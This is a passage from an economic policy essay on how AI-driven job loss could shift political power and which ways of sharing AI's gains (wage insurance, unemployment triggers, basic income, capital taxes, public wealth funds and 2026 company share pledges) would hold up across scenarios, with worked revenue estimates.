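Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, objects that people who talk of a "permanent underclass" treat ownership as the only thing that matters and ignore law, democracy and rights. Owners have only the powers the law gives them, and voters can change the law. Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026), makes a similar point about Americans, whose government could tax the leading AI companies, take them over or ban some kinds of automation. He expects the companies to accept milder policies to avoid these measures.

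Leicht thinks people outside the United States have more to fear. A Portuguese voter who loses her job to an American AI system has no vote on how the United States taxes the system's developer. Her government may not be able to count on buying the best AI. Leicht reports that in 2026 the US government used its export control powers in a dispute with Anthropic, and that this effectively cut off worldwide access to the company's Claude Fable 5 model.

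Retirees have defended their public income by voting. Borretti raises this objection to his own argument, and ranks the endurance of existing institutions as the most likely reason his fears might not come true. But many workers support generous pensions because they have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves. If machines did all the work, there would be no workers to take the pensioners' side.

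Far more people would also depend on public money. Suppose 90% of a country's voters live mainly on a government payment. A party that promised to abolish it would almost certainly lose, even if the richest 10% all voted for it. The 90% could still lose the payment if leaders ignored the election result, or if the owners of AI gained enough control over the media and the parties to keep the question off the ballot.

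### Would owners be safe?

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti argues that buying shares in AI companies would not protect people either. Once machines run the factories and plan the wars, shareholders would contribute nothing, and they would keep their property only because the state enforced their rights to it. A government at war could seize an AI company, and the machines would keep working for their new owner. States now have a good reason to respect property, since people work and invest less when they expect the government to take what they earn. Borretti thinks this reason would disappear because AI doesn't need the incentive. He also argues that competition between states would push politicians and generals aside.

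Beren Millidge points out in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that landowning aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital, yet over the next 100 to 200 years they became minor figures or lost their power entirely. They lost it mainly to other people, though, so their decline is better evidence that one elite can replace another than that all owners will lose control. Similarly, *against the permanent underclass* expects returns on capital to soar but doubts that capitalists could make their rule permanent.

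In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought is less worried about people who own capital. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to these owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn money, governments can tax it. He accepts that economic power among people would become very concentrated.

Borretti's and Davidson's arguments both imply that the state would become more important. A household that loses its savings today can usually still earn a wage, but in a fully automated economy, people with shares and people on benefits would both depend entirely on the government to honor their claims. If owners are as weak as Borretti thinks, a government that answers to voters could tax them heavily, so the owners' weakness would hurt the public only if voters had also lost control of the government.

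### How likely is concentrated power?

Davidson guesses that humanity as a whole losing power, even though developers can make AI do what people intend, is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. He reasons that only dozens of people lead the most important governments and AI companies, few enough to reach an agreement, and that they could ask truthful AI systems whether they were about to lose control. But small groups can still fail to cooperate, as arms races between two countries show. Davidson calls his notes very rough, and his ratio doesn't give the probability of either outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticizes the gradual scenarios for not explaining what would cause such a loss of control.

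Forethought's researchers have paid more attention to sudden seizures of power than to a gradual loss of influence. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. A small group with AI systems loyal only to itself would need far fewer people. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) include AI-enabled autocracy among the "grand challenges" of very rapid progress. They argue that people can't always leave such problems for better AI to solve, because some will arise early and some chances to prevent them will pass. Davidson thinks people would have more time to respond to a gradual loss of influence.

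In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but disastrous outcome in which rich and powerful people no longer depend on workers, so they undo reforms such as public education and have no reason to support a basic income. In this scenario, AI companies can also punish a whole country by withdrawing their services, much as workers once could by striking. In *Possible Futures*, Borretti (2026) treats concentrated power and a permanent underclass as separate scenarios. Power becomes concentrated if a few superintelligent systems reliably obey their operators, while an underclass forms if AI automates nearly all jobs without becoming superintelligent.

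In *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, Milanovic (2026) says he thinks technology founders want to remove far more decisions from popular control than governments already have by delegating them to expert bodies. This is a critic's reading of the founders' ideology, and even if it is right, it would be hard to get voters and courts to accept such a change.

### The weakest step

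The fourth step is the weakest for established democracies. Leaders who no longer need people's labor have less reason to share, but voters can still make them share. The step becomes much stronger if AI replaces the people who carry out a government's orders. Today, a president who wants to ignore an election needs officials, police officers and soldiers to obey him. If machines did their jobs and obeyed only him, most voters might be unable to enforce the result. Who controls those machines therefore matters more for political influence than how many people have jobs.

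Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If the share from company taxes rose towards those levels, they would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

The table applies invented tax rates of 30% on wages and 15% on capital income to three economies from earlier sections.

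| Economy | Wages | Capital income | Share of this revenue from wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60 | $40 | 75% |
| Extreme scenario for 2030 | $59.80 | $72.60 | 62% |
| Year 10 of the example based on Restrepo's model | $60 | $248 | 33% |

Even in the extreme scenario, the government would still get most of this revenue from wages in 2030. A low share also wouldn't necessarily mean that people had lost political influence, because Norway relies heavily on oil and remains a democracy. How governments act as the share falls would be more informative.

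| What to observe | Would support the argument | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on schools and benefits | Falls as a share of GDP while need grows | Keeps pace with GDP as wage taxes shrink |
| Elections fought over AI's gains | Winners can't carry out their promises | New taxes on AI profits pass and last |
| AI in the police and army | Obeys one leader, with no outside check | Courts and legislatures can stop unlawful orders |
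| Democracies with little need for workers | Voting rights or press freedom shrink | Both survive for decades |

Governments can cut school spending for ordinary reasons, such as a falling number of children, so interpreting the first row requires comparing countries that rely on wages to different degrees. The rules for AI in the police and army are the most useful early sign, because legislators can write them before machines replace many officers, while people still have the power to refuse orders.

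## Which ways of sharing the gains hold up across the scenarios?

Lawmakers could also decide in advance how to help people whose work loses value, even though they can't know how many will need help. In the invented regret table earlier, income support that rises with unemployment was the safest choice. Real programs are more complicated, and some that would work well in one scenario would fail in another. The ratings below are rough judgments of how programs would perform in the three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues modeled for 2030.

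| Policy | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Good, if tied to real vacancies | Good but slow | Helps too few people |
| Wage insurance | Good and cheap | Good | Little help without a new job |
| Support triggered by unemployment | Costs almost nothing | Misses many losses | Good at first, but current rules run out |
| Universal basic income | Expensive for the need | Expensive for the need | Good, if owners of capital pay |
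| Taxes on capital | Raise little | Raise a useful sum | Necessary |
| Public ownership | Pays little | Pays little unless the fund is huge | Good, if the fund owns the right assets |

### Retraining and wage insurance

How much retraining raises earnings depends heavily on the program. A large randomized evaluation of federal job training in the 2010s found little evidence that paying for courses raised earnings within 30 months. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed trials of programs that screen applicants and prepare them for jobs that local employers are trying to fill. These raised earnings by 12% to 34%, but the programs were small, and most trainees were low-paid workers rather than laid-off professionals such as accountants.

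In the extreme scenario, displaced office workers would have jobs worth training for, because wages in other jobs are a third higher than they would be without AI. But retraining that many people would be difficult. The scenario has over 20 million fewer cognitive jobs than in mid-2026, and the United States has fewer than a million registered apprentices.

Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they take a lower-paying job. If an accountant who earned $70,000 takes a job at $50,000, a program that covers half the gap pays her $10,000 a year. The United States offered a version that paid at most $10,000 over two years to workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age cutoff. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and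 the program paid for itself. In a Canadian randomized trial in the 1990s, wage insurance had only a small effect on how quickly people returned to work. The American program stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

The insurance doesn't help people who can't find a job, and in the extreme scenario almost 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed. It also doesn't help people who keep their jobs but take a pay cut. Covering the whole gap between a worker's old and new salaries would help more, but then neither she nor her new employer would have much reason to care how low the new salary was.

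### Support that switches on by itself

A trigger is a rule, written into law beforehand, that starts a policy when some statistic crosses a threshold. American unemployment insurance has had one since 1970. In states that use the broadest version of the rule, unemployed people can claim 13 extra weeks of benefits once unemployment reaches 6.5%, and 20 once it reaches 8%. Congress doesn't have to vote each time. Without a trigger, help can end on an arbitrary date. The extra $600 a week that Congress added during the pandemic ran out in July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10%.

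Peter Ganong and colleagues used bank records to study the $600 and found that it slowed people's return to work only slightly, even though it gave most recipients more than their old wages. This weakens the usual objection that generous benefits discourage people from looking for work. Jobs were scarce at the time, so the effect might be larger in a normal year, but jobs would also be scarce in the extreme scenario.

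The existing trigger suits recessions better than lasting displacement. The extra weeks stop unless unemployment is at least a tenth higher than in one of the two previous years, so if AI pushed unemployment to 12% and kept it there, they would end after about two years. A national trigger at 6.5% would never be met in the substantial scenario, where unemployment reaches only 4.6%. Nor would it be met in the version of the extreme scenario where pay adjusts at once, because unemployment is only 3.1% even though cognitive wages are 42% lower than without AI.

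A trigger designed for AI should therefore also respond to falling pay in exposed occupations and a falling share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs. Unemployment benefits usually exclude people who have never had a job, including many of the young people firms have stopped hiring.

### Universal basic income

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Growiec and colleagues report that trials have generally found little reduction in work and some improvement in well-being, but that no country has adopted a UBI permanently. In one of the largest American trials, the nonprofit OpenResearch, which Altman helped fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked one to two hours less per week than a comparison group that received $50 a month.

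Alaska comes closest to a permanent program. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, typically between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund that invests oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce employment, although more people worked part-time.

This evidence is a weak guide to a national UBI. The trial participants paid no extra tax to fund their payments, and they knew the payments would stop after three years. Alaska's dividend is too small to live on. However, the objection that a UBI discourages work matters less as AI improves, because the economy loses little when people do less of the work that machines can do.

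Cost is the stronger objection. Paying $1,000 a month to 270 million adults would cost $3.24 trillion a year, about 10% of US GDP and more than half of federal revenue. In the modest scenario, nearly all the money would go to people whose jobs AI had barely affected.

Growiec and colleagues also point out that equal payments don't narrow income differences by themselves. If one person has $20,000 and another has $200,000, giving each $12,000 leaves them $180,000 apart. The gap narrows only if the richer person pays more of the cost. The payment must also keep growing, because a fixed $12,000 would halve relative to the economy in five years if the economy grew by 15% a year. Owners of capital would have a reason to lobby against raising it.

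### Taxes on capital, computing and land

Governments can pay for large transfers only by taxing something that grows as wages shrink. Growiec and colleagues compared possible taxes in a model that combines human mental work, AI software, and physical capital such as chips and robots. Once AI can do every essential task in the model, physical capital is scarce relative to software, so its owners receive nearly all income. A tax on capital income then still raises plenty of money, but a "token tax" on AI use, named after the small pieces of text that language models process, raises almost nothing relative to the size of the economy.

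In the short run the order could be reversed, because ownership of AI companies is even more concentrated than ownership of capital in general. The long-run result also seems to depend on competition. If one company were the only supplier of the best software, it could keep charging a high price, and a token tax would still raise money.

Taxing capital can discourage investment. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick estimated that the large cut in US corporate taxes that took effect in 2018 raised corporate investment by about 11%, so a large increase would probably reduce it. As long as people still work for a living, lower investment would hurt them too. In Korinek and colleagues' model, workers bear almost the entire loss when firms add capital slowly. Governments can limit the damage by letting companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, so that the tax falls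 mainly on unusually high profits.

Owners can also move their profits. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinational companies shifted more than a third of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015. Growiec and colleagues discuss several ways around this:

- Governments could agree on common tax rates, though each would be tempted to undercut the others.
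- They could base a company's contribution on its sales in the country, since customers are harder to move than profits.
- They could tax land, which nobody can move. But natural resources earn less than 5% of income, so even taking half of that would raise at most 2.5% of GDP.
- They could sell permits to build robots and data centers, as *AI 2040* proposes. Companies would pay before they build, which makes evasion harder.

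Another option is a consumption tax, which doesn't penalize saving. Growiec and colleagues think it could work well while people still do much of the work. It is less effective against concentrated wealth. An owner who earns $10 million and spends $2 million pays tax on a fifth of his income, while a worker who spends everything she earns pays tax on all of it. An AI-run company that reinvested all its income would pay no consumption tax.

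### Public ownership

Instead of taxing owners, the public could own assets itself through a public wealth fund, which holds them for a population and pays the returns to it or spends them on it. The best-known example is Norway's. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, puts its value at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each citizen. Norway normally spends about 3% of the fund a year, or nearly $12,000 a person, through the government budget rather than paying it to individuals. But Norway has fewer than six million people, and building the fund took more than three decades of oil revenue.

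A second version, universal basic capital, gives each person a stake of their own. Growiec and colleagues rate it highly because the payments rise automatically with the value of capital and because it changes who owns things, not just who receives the income. They warn that people must not be able to sell their stakes. When Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many soon sold theirs for cash, and a small group of buyers ended up owning much of the country's industry.

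Public ownership works like insurance, because a stake pays a lot if AI transforms the economy and little if it doesn't. But if Growiec and colleagues are right that chips and robots will eventually earn nearly all income, a public fund that held shares only in AI developers could miss most of the gain. A fund that held shares in every large company would be safer.

A public dividend is not necessarily safe from politicians. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the state's dividend roughly in half when oil revenue fell, and lawmakers have argued about its size nearly every year since.

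### How much people would get

A fund worth $1 trillion that paid out 4% a year would distribute $40 billion:

$40 billion ÷ 270 million adults ≈ $150 each

To pay every adult $12,000 a year, the fund would need $81 trillion, about two and a half times US GDP.

A tax on the extra capital income from AI would pay more if AI transformed the economy. In the extreme scenario, capital income is 81.4% higher than it would be without AI. Capital's share without AI is 40%, so the increase equals about 32.6% of GDP. The right base is what GDP would be in 2030 without AI. US GDP is now around $32 trillion a year, and growth of about 2% a year would bring it to roughly $34 trillion in today's dollars. A 10% tax would then raise:

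0.10 × 0.326 × $34 trillion ≈ $1.1 trillion, or about $4,100 for each adult

The table repeats the calculation for the other scenarios. The last column shows the share of the extra capital income that the government would need in order to pay every adult $12,000 a year.

| Scenario | Extra capital income, share of GDP without AI | Yearly payment from a 10% tax | Share needed for $12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
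| Modest | 1.2% | $160 | More than all of it |
| Substantial | 7.6% | $950 | More than all of it |
| Extreme | 32.6% | $4,100 | 29% |

These payment estimates are too high, because some capital income has to replace worn-out equipment. Replacement takes about 40% of capital income in the US economy as a whole, which would reduce the $4,100 to around $2,500. Chips wear out or become obsolete faster than buildings, so the deduction could be larger. The calculation also assumes that the tax doesn't change how much companies invest or where they report their profits.

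A tax set as a percentage has an advantage when nobody knows which scenario is coming, because its revenue automatically rises and falls with the gains from AI. A fixed UBI commits the government to the same spending in all three scenarios, and in two of them owners' gains from AI couldn't cover it.

Who receives the money matters as much as the tax rate. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers lose income equal to about 12% of what GDP would be without AI. Replacing that income would take around 37% of the extra capital income if the government could pay only those workers. A universal payment large enough to compensate them would cost far more, because it would also go to builders and cleaners whose wages had risen by a third. But it would be difficult to identify who lost income because of AI, and people who narrowly failed to qualify would feel cheated.

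### The proposals of 2026

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* matched policies to the severity of job losses. He first wants governments to measure displacement better. To slow it, he suggests wage insurance, training grants, better matching of workers to jobs, and tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, he thinks long-term income support will probably be necessary. His examples include a UBI funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or by higher capital gains taxes, and accounts that give everyone some capital. This order makes sense because it delays the most expensive policies until they are needed. But he doesn't specify tax rates, payment levels or thresholds for moving from one stage to the next.

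On June 1, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger plan, in which AI companies would give half of their shares to a public wealth fund (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, report that Sam Altman then asked to meet him. Altman said he wanted the public to own part of AI companies but couldn't support 50%. Sanders wanted 50% so that the public would have a say in decisions, and his staff said the two did not agree on his main points.

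Zuckerman expects that OpenAI and Anthropic could each be worth $1 trillion or more. If each were worth $1 trillion, even Sanders's plan, which would put half of each company into a fund, would raise $1 trillion and pay each adult only about $150 a year. At first, the plan would mainly affect who controls the companies.

President Trump also liked the idea of a public stake. Cappelletti and Kim quote him describing "a partnership with the American public", and Zuckerman quotes his plan to talk to AI executives about "giving back something to the public", who he said would "become very rich". His administration had already acquired 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Zuckerman notes that economists on both the left and right object to a US wealth fund because the government runs a deficit and would have to borrow to invest. Donated shares would avoid the need to borrow. When Zuckerman wrote in late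 August, a fund was still only an idea.

OpenAI's plan is known mostly through news reports. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes an offer to donate 1% to 5% of the company's shares, after more than a year of discussions with White House officials. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Altman wanted every leading AI company to give 5%.

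Anthropic went furthest towards a concrete commitment. In October, its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund with 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The money could go to charities or directly to particular groups, such as workers affected by AI. On October 21, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that stockholders had yet to approve the plan and that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or benefit from it. In mid-November, ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) still described the 5% as a pledge. A week later, Anthropic (2026) completed its first sale of shares to the public, at $83 each.

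Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. At that price, a 5% stake would be worth about $48 billion, and a 4% annual payout from it would give each American adult $7 a year. The same money could make a real difference to a smaller group, such as 200,000 displaced workers, who would each get nearly $10,000 a year.

### What the companies would gain

Zuckerman suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owns shares loses money when its regulators delay a product, and voters who receive dividends may want the share price to rise. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the same conflict of interest. If a safety law would have cut a company's value by 10%, its shareholders would be better off giving away 5% of its shares to prevent it.

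The timing is also a reason for suspicion, since the announcement came amid a record-breaking share sale and growing public hostility to AI (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). Anthropic says none of the fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political donations, which answers part of the criticism.

Asking what the public could enforce is more useful than asking about motives, because motives are hard to prove and a selfish offer could still help people. Anthropic would own its fund outright, and the board would decide whether to increase the stake. Experts told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that the company has wide freedom in how it measures its benefit to society. An American who received nothing from the fund would have no claim against it. A tax or a fund created by law gives people more protection, because a later government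 would have to change the law in public to take it away.

### A workshop on slow and fast futures

On July 29 and 30, the nonprofit Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust brought 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organizations to Washington. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes how the participants looked for actions worth starting in 2026 under either of two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, people work fewer hours than they want and their earnings become less steady. In the fast one, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear.

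The participants voted on a list of proposals. In the discussions about the United States, more support went to:

- taxing AI wealth through capital gains and corporate taxes
- extending unemployment insurance to more people and making it more generous
- expanding Medicare and Social Security towards services that don't depend on having a job
- training through community colleges and apprenticeships
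- extending collective bargaining to more workers

Expanding existing programs is a sensible way to prepare for a fast future because their offices, staff and payment systems already exist. Some participants opposed government stakes in AI companies, even though politicians as different as Trump and Sanders had welcomed the idea in early June.

Some groups also wanted automatic triggers, while others replied that governments have only ever prepared for a crisis after one forced them to. That may well explain how such laws get passed, but the unemployment trigger of 1970 has worked through many later recessions. Lawmakers could use the next recession to pass a better trigger.

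Votes by 46 invited people measure support for the policies, but not how well the policies would work. Many participants doubted that their own proposals were big enough for the fast future.

### People outside the United States

Most of these plans would share American companies' wealth with Americans, although people all over the world will use AI and compete with it for work. If the $1 trillion fund paid everyone on Earth, each person would receive about $5 a year.

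Other governments can tax their own companies and landowners, but much of the profit from AI will belong to foreigners. In the earlier example of insurers who replace their clerks, a foreign AI company receives $60 million a year from a small country. A 5% levy on those sales would raise $3 million, far less than the $50 million in wages the clerks lose. Even a small levy can provoke the United States. Canada dropped its tax on large technology companies' digital revenue in 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

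A government can also buy shares in foreign AI and chip companies, as Norway's fund does. It can protect its citizens this way without anyone else's permission, but only if it has money to invest. Participants in the workshop's global discussions were wary of borrowing because many poorer countries already have heavy debts. They gave more support to open-source models trained on local data and to rules for government purchasing. They also differed from the American group on worker training, which they thought would matter most in a slow future. For a fast one, they leaned towards public investment and social protection, which poorer countries can least afford.
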